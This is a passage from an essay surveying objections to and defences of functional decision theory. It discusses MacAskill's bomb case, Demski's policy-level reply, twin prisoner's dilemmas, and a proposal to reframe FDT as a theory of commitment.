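MacAskill makes the same objection with a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and she has left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. Under FDT you should take the left box, because if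 your procedure led to that choice, the predictor would almost certainly have left the bomb out. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must let an agent who is certain of each option's result choose the option with the better result.

Demski defends the verdict by assessing policies from a point before the prediction. A policy of taking the right box costs $100. A policy of taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter noted that the answer depends on what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb and you see one, you can infer that you are not in the simulation and that the predictor has made a rare mistake, so you should take the right box.

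Someone could accept FDT's advice for twins but reject it for the bomb, on the grounds that neither twin knows what the other has done. She would then have to explain why the dependence stops mattering once an agent learns how things turned out. Greene and Levinstein can't easily take this position, because they want Molly to vote even when she is certain that Stephen's other supporters will. Molly's case is less shocking than the bomb only because voting is such a small burden for her.

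Critics of FDT have other explanations of why cooperating seems attractive. Schwarz suggests that a successful agent would care about other people. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each prisoner gets 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess, while one who confesses alone goes free and the other gets 10. Suppose a prisoner cares equally about both sentences. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 years either way. She can therefore stay silent under the causal rule. Caring about each other doesn't help Whiff and Poof, who already care about the same thing.

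MacAskill suggests assessing acts and characters separately, each by its causal effects. A cooperative character may be the right one to have, because other people often notice what someone is like and treat her accordingly, but defecting may still be the right act. On this view, twins who never meet again should defect.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a forum post from July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse and proposes reading theories like FDT as theories of commitment. Many causal decision theorists could agree that the twins should commit to cooperating if they could do so together beforehand. They would deny that this gives a twin who never made such a commitment any reason to act as if she had.
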